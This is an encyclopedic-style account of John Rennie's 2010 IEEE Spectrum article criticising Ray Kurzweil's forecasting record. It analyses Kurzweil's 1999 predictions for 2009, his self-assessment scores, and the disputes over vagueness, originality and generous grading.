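# John Rennie's "Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism" (IEEE Spectrum, 2010)

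## The article and the predictions it examined

*Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an article by the science journalist John Rennie in the December 2010 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, examines the forecasting record of the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Rennie argued that Kurzweil's results did not justify his fame as a prophet of technology. He said that the predictions that had clearly come true were often unoriginal, and that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that hardly any outcome could refute them. Much of the argument concerns *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book in which Kurzweil described life in 2009. By the time Rennie wrote, Kurzweil had told another critic that 102 of his 108 predictions for that year were correct or essentially correct. Kurzweil then defended his record prediction by prediction in a long self-assessment, *How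 My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

### Kurzweil in 2010

Kurzweil was an inventor long before he was a forecaster. In high school he wrote software that composed music in the style of classical composers, which got him onto the television game show *I've Got a Secret* in 1965. He later invented the first optical scanner that could read print in any typeface. To turn it into a reading machine for blind people, he directed the development of the first flatbed scanner of its kind and the first text-to-speech synthesizer. He also led the teams that developed a synthesizer that could recreate the sound of a grand piano and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition system on the market, according to the biographical note to his Scientific American essay *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*. Several of his predictions for 2009 concern speech recognition, a technology he had built and sold.

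His second career rested on three books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* came out in 1990, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999, and *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. The "singularity" is the point at which computers become clever enough to design still cleverer ones, after which, in Kurzweil's account, change goes beyond what humans can imagine. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation, and he had a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

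By 2009 Kurzweil was also making money from forecasting. The Newsweek profile *I, Robot* (2009) reported that he gave 70 speeches a year for $30,000 each, which comes to about $2.1 million. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded Singularity University, a California school that taught executives and graduate students how to plan for exponential change. Around its launch, KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* reported that the school had Google's backing and charged $25,000 for a nine-week summer course and $12,000 for three days of executive training. Rennie reported in late 2010 that the summer course, by then ten weeks long, still cost $25,000 and that a nine-day executive session cost $15,000.

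### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, according to which the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially and predictably. Price-performance is what a unit of money buys, such as calculations per second per dollar. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factof 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years, so one that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Kurzweil claims that growth in computation is "doubly exponential", meaning that the rate of growth itself rises, and he traces it back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. In his account, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, is only the fifth technology to sustain this growth. He argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, and that pressure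 for further growth leads to the next one, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He limits the law to information technology, and notes that the number of blades on men's razors, for example, does not keep doubling.

Kurzweil also says that the law doesn't predict which project, company or technical standard will win in the market. A forecaster can use a price-performance curve to estimate how much computing $1,000 will buy in 2009. But whether people will then dictate their letters or wear their computers as jewellery also depends on habits, rival products and software, and so does much of what Kurzweil wrote about 2009. He suggests that his most important predictions may be the ones implicit in his graphs. If so, the law could still hold even if the 2009 list scored poorly, and a good score would support the law only indirectly.

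### The scenarios for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has scenarios for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, followed by speculation about how intelligent beings will regard the universe thousands of years from now. Kurzweil wrote the scenarios in the present tense, as reports from each year. The first opens with "It is now 2009" and covers computers, education, disability, communication, business, politics, the arts, warfare, medicine and philosophy. He ends this chapter, like others in the book, with a dialogue between himself and an invented character from the future. Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder* (2009), a blog post that reproduces the 2009 scenario, calls this device "goofy". The dialogues make the predictions harder to score, because it is not always obvious whether a remark is a forecast or a joke.

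The chapter's predictions are also hard to count because Kurzweil wrote running prose, so a grader has to decide where one prediction stops and the next begins. One sentence, for example, says that people mainly use portable computers and that these are much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years before. In the self-assessment, Kurzweil counts this sentence as two predictions and marks both correct. His total for the year rose from 108 in January 2010 to 147 in the self-assessment, though the book had not changed.

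A few of the predictions contain a number, such as the one that a $1,000 personal computer will perform about a trillion calculations per second. Far more depend on words like "most", "typically" and "commonly", without specifying what share of people or machines would satisfy them. Kurzweil and his critics argued over the word "common" for much of 2010.

How much foresight the predictions required depends partly on when Kurzweil made them. He says he wrote the book in 1996 and 1997, which would be twelve or thirteen years before the date of its 2009 scenario. But he kept adding to the text after that. By his own description, its chart of computing power runs through 1998, and Rennie found a footnote citing a New York Times story of 3 May 1998. The safest comparison for any prediction is therefore with what was on sale or in the newspapers by mid-1998.

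### Rennie and IEEE Spectrum

Rennie was editor in chief of Scientific American from 1994 to 2009. When the article appeared, he was writing and blogging independently and teaching journalism at New York University. IEEE Spectrum is the flagship magazine of the IEEE. In *For Other Publications*, a list of his freelance work, Rennie describes the IEEE as the world's largest professional organisation for engineering and the applied sciences. The magazine's core readers are the engineers and computer scientists who belong to the IEEE, and they were well placed to know whether a given kind of chip or display was in common use.

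Both Rennie and IEEE Spectrum had dealt with the subject before. In September 2003, Scientific American, then run by Rennie, published an editorial sceptical of Kurzweil's ideas about merging brains and machines, and Kurzweil replied with a letter in the January 2004 issue, as KurzweilAI's *Planning A Head* (2003) records. The editorial was attributed to "the editors", so it is unclear how much of it was Rennie's own. IEEE Spectrum had published a special report on the singularity in 2008, and its executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, had publicly attacked the idea of uploading minds into computers.

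Rennie's most direct earlier criticism of Kurzweil was *How to Build a Brain Wrong*, a blog post of 17 August 2010. Wired had just reported Kurzweil's view that engineers might simulate a human brain within two decades. According to Wired, Kurzweil reasoned from the genome, whose three billion base pairs hold about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million when compressed. He attributed half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with roughly a million lines of code. Rennie replied that nobody yet understood how nervous systems work, so any estimate of the brain's capacity was suspect. Against the genome argument, he relied on the biologist PZ Myers, who had objected that genes supply molecular tools for growing a brain but contain no design of the finished organ.

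Kurzweil protested that Myers had not been at the talk and had trusted faulty press reports. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, he denied ever proposing to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Because Rennie had relied on the Wired report and on Myers, the complaint also weakens that part of Rennie's post, but not his more general point about the state of neuroscience. Nobody in 2010 could check a forecast for 2030. Rennie ended by asking how credible Kurzweil's technological predictions were in general, and promised to say more about the track record later.

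### The exchange of 2010

In December 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Disappointment in the Future*, which passed on a list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, compiled by a member of the ImmInst web forum, with the comment that things were "not looking good". Michael Anissimov, who ran the blog Accelerating Future and by Rennie's account seemed to admire Kurzweil, used the list in a January 2010 post naming seven predictions that appeared to be wrong. Kurzweil replied by letter on 17 January. He objected to the choice of seven predictions out of 108, gave totals for the whole set, and promised a prediction-by-prediction analysis soon.

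Rennie noted that this analysis had still not come out when he wrote his article. He had the book, the totals in the letter and Kurzweil's defence of the items Anissimov had questioned, but no grades for the other hundred or so. He could only guess how Kurzweil had scored the predictions about self-driving cars or continuous economic growth.

The article was online by 30 November 2010, when a blogger at Futurismic linked to it via Slashdot. The bibliographic record for Rennie (2010), *Ray Kurzweil's slippery futurism*, lists it on pages 24 to 28 of the December print issue. The science writer Carl Zimmer cited it with approval in Psychology Today (2010) on 8 December. A staff blogger at the Long Now Foundation, which hosts Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, called it excellent and added that Kurzweil deserved praise for making his predictions publicly.

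Rennie's article was probably not the cover story of the December 2010 issue, although some accounts say it was. In The Bean Stalk's *Kurzweil Part 2* (2011), a blogger who had criticised Kurzweil a year earlier called it the "cover article". But Boston University announced that two of its researchers, Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler, were on the cover of that issue. Their feature on brain-like computing, *The brain of a new machine* (2010), on pages 30 to 37, seems to have been the main story, though Rennie's title may also have been on the cover.

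Kurzweil's self-assessment is dated October 2010, but it circulated widely only in late December, after Rennie's article, and some readers took it for a reply. The version on Kurzweil's website is later still. It cites a Samsung announcement of December 2010 and credits Facebook with more than 800 million active users, a figure that Facebook announced in September 2011. Kurzweil therefore kept revising the text for at least most of a year, and some of its evidence did not exist when he first graded himself. On 30 December 2010, the editors of IEEE Spectrum added a comment to Rennie's online article, regretting a word of their own that had slipped into the text and that Kurzweil had made much of.

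### Rennie's thesis and his concessions

Rennie's main complaint is that many of Kurzweil's predictions are true if read loosely, for their general drift, but then add little to what other people were already saying. Taken literally, they are much more informative, but a good many are false. Rennie holds that Kurzweil switches between the two readings as it suits him, objecting to "myopic" literalism in his critics and then defending himself on the exact wording. He also finds that Kurzweil often combines correct statements with slightly wrong ones, which makes it hard to judge a prediction right or wrong. Rennie does not score the predictions himself. He calls the scoring "a difficult and contentious exercise" and argues from examples, which leaves him open to the objection Kurzweil had already made to Anissimov, that a critic can pick examples that suit his case.

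Rennie concedes that Kurzweil's genius is "beyond dispute" and that he "got a lot right" about 2009. He considers Kurzweil "very good on trends", extremely well informed about technologies in development, and perceptive about how one feeds into another, especially over the near term. He also thinks it fair to allow Kurzweil some latitude on dates. The article would do little to put off a reader who goes to Kurzweil for a sense of where computing is heading.

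Rennie has two reasons for pressing the matter anyway. One is that Kurzweil's speaking fees, books and courses all depend on the belief that he can predict the future. In his later note on the article, Rennie extends this point to the singularity, which people find credible partly because they think Kurzweil's earlier predictions came true. Audiences make this inference, but it is weak even if those predictions did come true, because being right about laptops in 2009 is weak evidence about artificial minds in 2029.

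The other reason comes from Kurzweil himself, who says he took up forecasting because he saw that most inventions fail through bad timing. They work, but they reach the market too early or too late. Rennie holds him to that standard, arguing that a company that had planned its products around self-driving cars or widespread speech translation by the book's dates "could be in trouble", and that learning the prediction was only a few years off wouldn't help its investors.

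## The charge that the predictions were vague or unoriginal

Rennie argues in IEEE Spectrum that many of Kurzweil's predictions are false if read literally and contain little that was new if read loosely. A prediction is informative to the extent that it rules out outcomes, and a loose reading rules out very little. So Rennie's two complaints, that most of the predictions "border on the unfalsifiable" and that the clearest successes lack originality, are closely connected.

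The dilemma doesn't hold for every prediction. Kurzweil predicted, when most computers sat on desks, that people in 2009 would mainly use portable ones. According to figures he cites from the research firm iSuppli, worldwide laptop sales first passed desktop sales in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Sales aren't quite the same as use, but the prediction was close to literally true and it wasn't empty. Rennie thinks nobody would dispute it. He therefore has to argue example by example, and his first example comes from a talk, not from the 1999 book.

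### Computers that would "disappear" by 2010

Kurzweil (2005) said in a February TED talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Devices would write images directly to the retina to provide full-immersion virtual reality, and people would interact with "virtual personalities".

Rennie accepts that Kurzweil did not mean that every computer would vanish, and charitably reads him as predicting that phones, tablets, cars and key chains would take over much of what only computers used to do. But that was already happening in 2005. Smartphones had appeared in the mid-1990s, Microsoft had introduced pocket and tablet versions of Windows in 2000 and 2001, and the Treo and BlackBerry phones both came out in 2002. Rennie suspected that much of the TED audience had such devices in their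 pockets. That is a reasonable guess, since at Kurzweil's *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), a talk to the Council on Foreign Relations that November, the host began by asking people to turn off their cell phones and BlackBerries. On this reading, Kurzweil predicted only that digital devices would get smarter, smaller and more popular.

Kurzweil had defenders on this point before Rennie wrote. Marcott (2010), in *Prediction*, a post for the MIT Alumni Association, quoted a comment by Chris Grayson on the TED forum. Grayson pointed out that when Kurzweil spoke there was no iPhone, no "true" smartphone and no multi-touch product on the market, and that augmented reality was still speculative. He was willing to forgive a delay of a year or two. Grayson was wrong that there were no multi-touch products, since FingerWorks was selling multi-touch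 keyboards before Apple bought it in 2005, but no phone had a multi-touch screen. He was also right that an iPhone of 2010 could do far more than a Treo, so Rennie understates the change when he says that the computer had "already disappeared" in 2005. But Kurzweil didn't mention touchscreens or phones in this passage, so he can't take credit for those features.

Kurzweil did mention the retina in his 2005 TED talk. Three years earlier, Kurzweil (2002), in *Accelerating Intelligence*, had made almost the same forecast for 2009 and explained it more fully. He expected eyeglasses and contact lenses to write the display onto the retina, and the electronics to be "invisibly embedded in our glasses and clothing". A year after TED, Kurzweil (2006) expected the retinal images "early in the next decade" and added that people would no longer have to carry displays around, as they do with smartphones.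 So by "disappear" Kurzweil meant something quite specific, which nobody could have called old news in 2005 and which was plainly false in 2010. Rennie quotes the words about the retina but bases his argument on smartphones, and so doesn't use his best evidence.

Rennie also leaves out Kurzweil's next remark in the talk, that these trends would reach "full maturity" in 2029, so he evidently saw 2010 as an early stage. That is a fair point in Kurzweil's favour, but "will disappear" is still a stronger claim than "will begin to shrink".

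Kurzweil made similar predictions for 2010 in *The Singularity Is Near*, and his later comments on them bear on the charge of vagueness. He concedes that his wording about displays in eyeglasses was "unclear", because a reader could not tell whether the technology would merely exist or be common. On full-immersion virtual reality, he says that the games industry is "rapidly moving in this direction", which implies that it had not arrived. For computers that are "essentially invisible", he cites 3.8 billion embedded microprocessors shipped in 2009 and says a typical home contains 30 to 100. This is the loose reading again, and Rennie's objection applies because embedded chips already far outnumbered desktop computers when Kurzweil made the prediction.

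### The network forecast of 1990

Admirers often cite Kurzweil's forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that early in the 21st century personal computers would be portable, communicate wirelessly, and be "gateways to international networks of libraries, data bases, and information services". This came true on almost any reading, so Rennie criticizes it as unoriginal rather than false.

Rennie's main precedent is Minitel, the French system that let telephone subscribers look up numbers, buy train tickets, order goods and exchange messages on a free terminal. On 15 September 1987 the New York Times reported that the French were using almost three million of these terminals. An industry association estimated that 40 online services in the United States had 750,000 customers that year, and hobbyists ran hundreds or perhaps thousands of electronic bulletin boards. Rennie also cites 1980s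 fiction, above all William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), which popularised the word "cyberspace". Gibson has said that he knew nothing about computers when he wrote it, and Rennie concludes that such ideas were already circulating.

Several of Rennie's facts need correcting:

- He says that the World Wide Web "debuted publicly in December 1993". Tim Berners-Lee announced it on a public newsgroup in August 1991. Rennie may have been thinking of Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular, which reached Windows and Macintosh users in late 1993.
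- He dates the free French terminals to 1981, which was a year of local trials. The national service followed in 1982.
- He says that American online services cost up to $12 a minute, or $720 an hour. He probably meant $12 an hour, which is roughly what CompuServe charged.
- He cites the World Bank for growth in Internet access from 2 million people in 1990 to 124 million in 2000. Those numbers fit the United States alone. The world had around 400 million users in 2000.

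None of these slips damages his argument. The Web came after Kurzweil's book on either date, and Minitel came well before it.

A more serious weakness is that the precedents only partly match the forecast. A Minitel was a wired terminal with almost no computing power of its own, and the system served one country. Kurzweil described a portable, wireless machine on international networks, with software that would find and organise information for its owner. Novelists don't commit to dates, and *Blade Runner*, which is also on Rennie's list, has hardly any computer networks in it. Rennie could have made a stronger case with two other precedents. Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox, described a portable computer for children, the Dynabook, in 1972. Apple's 1987 concept film *Knowledge Navigator* showed a professor talking to a folding tablet that searched for research papers over a network.

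Kurzweil's predictions also preceded events by somewhat less time than he suggests. He says he wrote the book in the mid-1980s. But a passage he reprints from it refers to a "major step backward" in China, evidently the crackdown of June 1989, so he was still revising the text about a year before publication.

Rennie grants that precedent "does not discredit" the forecast. He objects to people who praise Kurzweil for having the idea first. This seems right, since earlier forecasts don't make a later one less true. They only reduce the credit due to the later forecaster, by an amount that depends on how likely informed people thought the outcome was. The New York Times article helps Kurzweil as well as Rennie. It began by saying that the vision of Americans reading the news and paying bills on home computers "has proved illusory". Rennie takes this as a sign that the idea was old enough to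 have disappointed people. But it also means that Kurzweil, who still expected the vision to come true in America, was disagreeing with a good deal of informed opinion. To settle how much credit he deserves, we would need to know what other informed people expected in 1990, not just who had already had the idea.

Rennie was at least right that people forget the precedents. In September 2010 Edward Weinberger, a reader of Marcott's post, commented that nobody had predicted the personal computer or the Internet.

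### The "fish-eye lens"

Rennie makes a different complaint about the 1999 book, comparing its mixtures of correct and slightly wrong statements to the world seen through a fish-eye lens. A single sentence can seem both right and wrong mainly because it combines several claims.

Suppose a forecaster writes sentences that each join four independent claims, and each claim has an 80 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that all four come true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A grader who requires the whole sentence to be true would then pass about two in five of the forecaster's sentences, while one who grades each claim separately would mark about 80 per cent of them correct.

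Rennie's first example is the sentence on wearable computers. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, which was true, and that they would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers "on and around their bodies", linked by a "body LAN" (local area network). Rennie is willing to count phones, music players and even credit cards with chips as computers, and loosely as clothing or jewellery. Even so, he asks who carries more than a dozen, and how many of them are networked, apart from a phone and its Bluetooth earpiece.

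His question is a little stricter than the text, because Kurzweil wrote "at least" a dozen and included computers around the body. Kurzweil relies on this wider area in his count. He imagines someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod and a headset in their pockets, and a computer and a printer in front of them. Many of these devices contain more than one computer, which brings him "close to a dozen". He expects the total to pass a dozen very soon, because new chips have two, four or eight processing cores and he counts each core as a computer. By this method, the number of computers around a person can double when they buy a new laptop. A reader in 1999 would surely not have understood the prediction that way.

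Kurzweil defends his prediction about wearables mostly by disputing the meaning of "personal computers". He says the term should not cover only what shops sell under that name, since an iPod or a smartphone is also a computer that serves one person. This is reasonable, and Rennie had already accepted it. Kurzweil also says he predicted that such devices would be common, not that all computers would take this form. As evidence he cites phones in shirt pockets and on belt loops, iPod nanos worn on blouses or on runners' sleeves, health monitors woven into undergarments, computers in hearing aids, a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, and an Adidas running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole.

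Most of this evidence concerns things that people carry, and a phone in a shirt pocket isn't embedded in the shirt. In the overview of his self-assessment, Kurzweil writes that computers are "embedded in shirt pockets". In the detailed entry he writes that they are "commonly found" there, which is accurate but isn't what he predicted. He cites a VDC Research estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009, of which about 25 million were embedded in clothing. That is 5 per cent of the wearable total, or roughly one for every 270 people in the world. Kurzweil had never defined "common", so it is unclear whether this qualifies.

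If Kurzweil relaxes the definition further, the prediction becomes unoriginal, which is the other half of Rennie's dilemma. Watches had contained chips since the 1970s, and the PalmPilot, a computer that fitted in a shirt pocket, went on sale in 1996. Kurzweil says that portable computers were large, heavy devices "carried under your arm" when he made the prediction in the 1990s. He says almost the same about the early 2000s when he defends his predictions for 2010, although the iPod, the Treo and the BlackBerry were on the market by then. These descriptions make the existing technology look more primitive, so his predictions seem to have needed more foresight.

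Schools are Rennie's other main example. Kurzweil correctly expected more classroom technology, teaching software and distance learning. But he also wrote that students of all ages would typically have a thin, tablet-like computer weighing less than a pound, operated mainly by voice and with a pencil-like pointer. Rennie asks whether anyone would recognise the schools of 2010 in this description.

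Kurzweil defends the tablet prediction by matching each feature to a different device. For ownership, he cites a 2006 survey in which 97 per cent of college undergraduates had their own computer. For weight, he cites smartphones. For the tablet shape, he cites the iPad, which weighed 1.5 pounds and went on sale in 2010, after the predicted date. But he had described a single device with all of these features, and students did not typically own one. He also accepts a finger in place of the pencil. Elsewhere in the education list he concedes more, and marks as wrong his prediction that people would create most text by speaking.

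The computers students used in 2009 were much more like the one Kurzweil described in 1990 than the one he described in 1999. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he imagined every child with a laptop the size of a large book, with a keyboard and a trackball or mouse, connected to a wireless network. He expected such machines to be widespread in schools by about 2010. That was still too optimistic, because according to the self-assessment only a little over a quarter of American school districts had even a partial programme to give each student a laptop.

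Rennie is less fair about teachers. According to him, Kurzweil predicted that they would "attend primarily to issues of motivation, psychological well-being, and socialization" while software did the instruction. But Kurzweil begins that sentence in the book by saying that ordinary teaching, with a person in front of a class, "is still prevalent". Rennie omits this, which makes the prediction look much more wrong than it was. Yet the full sentence also illustrates his point about loopholes, because Kurzweil can point to the opening words if teachers still mostly teach, or to the rest if software takes over.

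### The cancer drugs

Rennie's clearest example of Kurzweil making a cautious claim while hinting at a bolder one concerns angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that stop a tumour from growing the blood vessels that feed it. In the main text, Kurzweil suggested only that such treatments would help to reduce cancer. But his footnote cites a 1998 New York Times story about the drugs eradicating tumours in mice. Rennie says the story is notorious among science writers for overhyping the research.

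The bold version of the prediction appears in one of the dialogues. Kurzweil's invented interviewer, speaking from the future, tells him that his prediction was "actually quite understated" because bioengineered treatments, particularly antiangiogenesis drugs, have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies, "Well, that's just not a prediction I was willing to make."

One can read the exchange as a joke, or even as candour, since Kurzweil tells the reader how far he is prepared to go. It would be unfair to hold the interviewer's claim against him. His own list of 147 predictions includes only the modest version, that bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer and other diseases. The American death rate from cancer fell about 11 per cent between 1999 and 2007, from 200.7 to 178.2 per 100,000 people, and Kurzweil names better imaging as one major reason.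 Avastin, the first angiogenesis inhibitor for cancer, reached the American market in 2004 and typically extended patients' lives by months. If the drugs had done what the interviewer described, readers would probably have remembered the dialogue as one of the most impressive forecasts in the book.

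## The charge of generous grading, and Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice within a year and gave himself a lower score the second time. Rennie's IEEE Spectrum article summarized the totals in Kurzweil's January 2010 letter as a claim to be "at least 94.4 percent accurate".

| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 letter | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the end of 2009 | 89 (82.4%) | 115 (78.2%) |
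| Essentially correct | 13 (12.0%) | 12 (8.2%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (2.8%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| Wrong or about ten years off | 3 (2.8%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

The 94.4 per cent comes from adding the top two grades, which gives 102 of 108. The same sum in the self-assessment is 127 of 147, or 86.4 per cent. The scores fall to 82.4 and 78.2 per cent, respectively, if we count only the predictions that Kurzweil considered correct by the end of 2009.

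The three failures seem to be the same in the letter and the self-assessment. In the letter, Kurzweil described two predictions as about ten years off and one as tongue-in-cheek and "just wrong". In the self-assessment, he puts intelligent roads about ten years off, says that people may plausibly create most text by speaking within ten years, and calls his forecast of a trillion-dollar company "somewhat tongue-in-cheek". So his longer list has no more failures than the shorter one, but many more partial successes.

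### How the count affects the score

A blogger at The Bean Stalk accused Kurzweil of inflating the number of predictions so that they were nearly impossible to go through. Checking 147 entries is laborious, but the longer list didn't make his record look better, since both percentages fell.

Splitting a passage can still improve Kurzweil's score on it. He divides the passage on portable and wearable computers into five items. He marks three correct (people mainly use portable computers, these are lighter and thinner, and computers are common in clothing and jewellery) and two essentially correct (high-resolution displays on devices as small as rings, and a dozen computers around the body). All five count as successes in his 86.4 per cent. Even by his own grades for the parts, the passage could not have been called correct by the end of 2009 if treated as one compound prediction. Splitting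 hurts his score on the description of students' computers, which yields one "essentially correct", one "partially correct" and one "wrong".

The list also gives a lot of weight to things Kurzweil was making himself. Nine items concern reading systems for children, dyslexic students and blind people. Kurzweil marks all nine correct, and for each he cites a product or a study from a company he founded. He is open about this, and the products were real. But predicting a reading machine and then building it shows skill at inventing more than at forecasting.

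Some of the evidence is also too late, since "correct" is supposed to mean correct by the end of 2009. Kurzweil marks as correct his prediction that telephone calls "routinely" include high-resolution moving images, though he concedes that most American carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. Part of his evidence is Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010.

### The "essentially correct" rule

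Kurzweil calls a prediction essentially correct if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a few years. He sets no firm limit for the 2009 list, and speaks of "the next year or couple of years". For his separate predictions for 2010, he accepts anything that comes true by 2013. He defends the rule by saying that he had specified his predictions by decade. He adds that his critics say he is out by decades or centuries, or that the things he describes will never happen, rather than that he is a few years out.

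Kurzweil illustrates this with his 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film that Kurzweil was about to release, an artificial character called Ramona fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that in such a case the money would go to Kapor's chosen foundation, but argues that his own vision of the future would still have been "essentially correct", because Kapor doubts that a machine will pass for centuries, if ever.

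That is a good argument about who had the better general picture. A pass in 2033 would be far closer to Kurzweil's expectation than to the one he attributes to Kapor, and four years is a modest error in a forecast made 27 years ahead. The argument is weaker for 2009. Kurzweil was still adding to the book in 1998, so three extra years would make the forecast period about a quarter longer. If the price-performance of computers doubles every year, as he says, the same money would also buy eight times as much computing power after those three years. Anissimov was also complaining about what had happened by 2009. He did not claim that translating telephones were centuries away, so their arrival in 2011 or 2012 would not have proved him wrong.

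Another weakness of the rule is that it relies on a new forecast by the same forecaster, so an optimist can move a lot of misses into this grade. In 2010 nobody could know whether the twelve late predictions would soon come true, so Kurzweil graded them by his own expectations. One of these predictions was that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most embedded in appliances and communication systems. Kurzweil cites a VDC Research estimate of about 30 per home. He then adds three dozen for a car, which makes about 66, and concludes that the total for many homes approximates 100.

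Still, this affects only twelve predictions. If they are not counted as correct, the score falls from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent, which is not a disaster for Kurzweil. The 115 predictions he calls simply correct matter much more, and they include most of the ones whose wording he and his critics dispute.

### "Used", "commonly used" and "most"

Kurzweil's predictions have different thresholds, depending on their wording. A device is "used" if a few soldiers wear it. It is "commonly used" if ordinary people, or at least people in the relevant trade, often come across it. "Most" means more than half. A fair grader should judge each prediction by its own threshold, and Kurzweil does this inconsistently.

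Kurzweil's defence of his prediction about displays in eyeglasses is sound. He wrote only that such displays "are also used", and he can point to products from Microvision, Brother and NEC and to the US Army's Stryker Brigade. He gives a lower grade, "essentially correct", to his more ambiguous prediction for 2010, so he does recognise the distinction. But predicting only that such displays would exist took little foresight, because engineers at the University of Washington had already built displays that scanned images onto the retina in the early 1990s.

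Kurzweil's prediction about three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, is harder to defend. He predicted that they would be "commonly used" and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. In the January letter he wrote that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today" were three-dimensional. Rennie replied that they were a niche product. He cited a 2008 survey by Yole Développement, which projected that even in 2015 they would make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest.

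In the self-assessment, Kurzweil limits the claim to most semiconductors made for image sensors and MEMS (microscopic mechanical devices such as motion sensors). He concedes that 3-D chips are "not yet commonly used in all chips". He also cites a projection much like Rennie's, that chips with the newest kind of vertical connection would reach 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. He expects those connections in memory in 2012 and in microprocessors in 2014. A component that is standard in cameras can be called common, so the prediction isn't plainly false. But Kurzweil still marks it correct after withdrawing the broad claim he first used to defend it.

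Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones "for many language pairs" and that they would be a routine capability of a personal computer. He acknowledges that none was on sale as of June 2009. His main example is Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English from October 2009 and added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic only in 2010. It became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil allows that "one could argue" about how common its use is, but rates the prediction "essentially correct". The blogger at The Bean Stalk objected that Apple advertised more than 300,000 apps and that an app can exist without being commonly used. The number of language pairs is an even clearer problem, because the prediction said "many" and Jibbigo had one in 2009.

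Kurzweil made nearly the same prediction in his passage on disability, where he wrote that listening machines would translate speech in real time, so hearing people would commonly use them too. He explains that this "refers to a 'translating telephone'", cites the same app, and marks the prediction correct.

Kurzweil grades some predictions about majorities even more generously. He marks correct the claim that most portable computers have no keyboards, because he counts music players, cameras, phones and game players as computers. He defends this wide definition by pointing out that the full passage refers to devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor the body and give directions. But most music players and cameras of 2009 did none of those things. He also marks correct his prediction that at least half of all transactions would take place online. Many readers in 1999 would have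 thought this meant shopping, but he includes automated share trading and the foreign exchange market, which turned over $3.2 trillion a day in 2007.

### Text created by speech

Kurzweil's grades for dictation are the easiest to compare, because he made almost the same prediction under two topics. Under computers, he predicted that "the majority of text" would come from dictation software, and he marks this partially correct. Under education, he predicted that "most textual language is created by speaking", and he marks this wrong.

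The two items differ slightly. The computer item also says that people still use keyboards and that the software is more accurate than human transcriptionists. If those parts were true, its better grade could be fair. But the education item also says that keyboards still exist, and Kurzweil gives it no credit for that. He also doesn't base the better grade on accuracy. He says that phones have only just become able to handle dictation, that two dictation apps became popular at the end of 2009, and that the practice should spread. He makes much the same points about the education item, but adds that most text is not created this way.

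"Wrong" seems the better grade for the central claim in both entries. The blogger at The Bean Stalk was sure that the Dragon dictation app did not account for the majority of text, and Kurzweil concedes the point in both entries. His inconsistent grading of the two changes only one grade out of 147, but it shows that his grades depended partly on where in the list a prediction fell.

### The predictions Rennie could not place

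Rennie suggested that the tongue-in-cheek prediction might have been the one about intelligent roads, cancer or continuous economic growth, but it was none of these. The table gives Kurzweil's grades for them and the other predictions Rennie questioned.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade |
|---|---|
| Computers are common in clothing and jewellery | Correct |
| Devices with high-resolution displays range from rings to thin books | Essentially correct |
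| People have at least a dozen networked computers around them | Essentially correct |
| Students have their own tablets weighing under a pound | Essentially correct |
| Students mainly use voice and a pencil-like pointer | Partially correct |
| Schools rely increasingly on teaching software | Essentially correct |
| Three-dimensional chips are commonly used | Correct |
| Displays in eyeglasses are used | Correct |
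| Translating telephones are commonly used | Essentially correct |
| Intelligent roads carry long-distance traffic | Wrong |
| The economy has expanded continuously | Correct |
| The greatest gains are in the stock market | Partially correct |
| Bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll from cancer | Correct |

Kurzweil had predicted that a car's guidance system would lock onto sensors in the highway, so that the driver could "sit back and relax". He calls this prediction wrong but expects driverless cars in about ten years. He cites Google's test cars, which had covered 140,000 miles, and four driverless vans that had travelled from Italy to China. These vehicles didn't depend on sensors in the road, so their success would support his prediction that cars would drive themselves more than his account of how they would do it.

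The joke was about a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" worth more than a trillion dollars. Kurzweil meant Microsoft, which was worth about a quarter of that. He notes that PetroChina had briefly passed a trillion dollars in 2007 and that Beijing arguably fits the description. But he had not been thinking of foreign companies, so he marks the prediction wrong, even though a literal reading would have made it correct.

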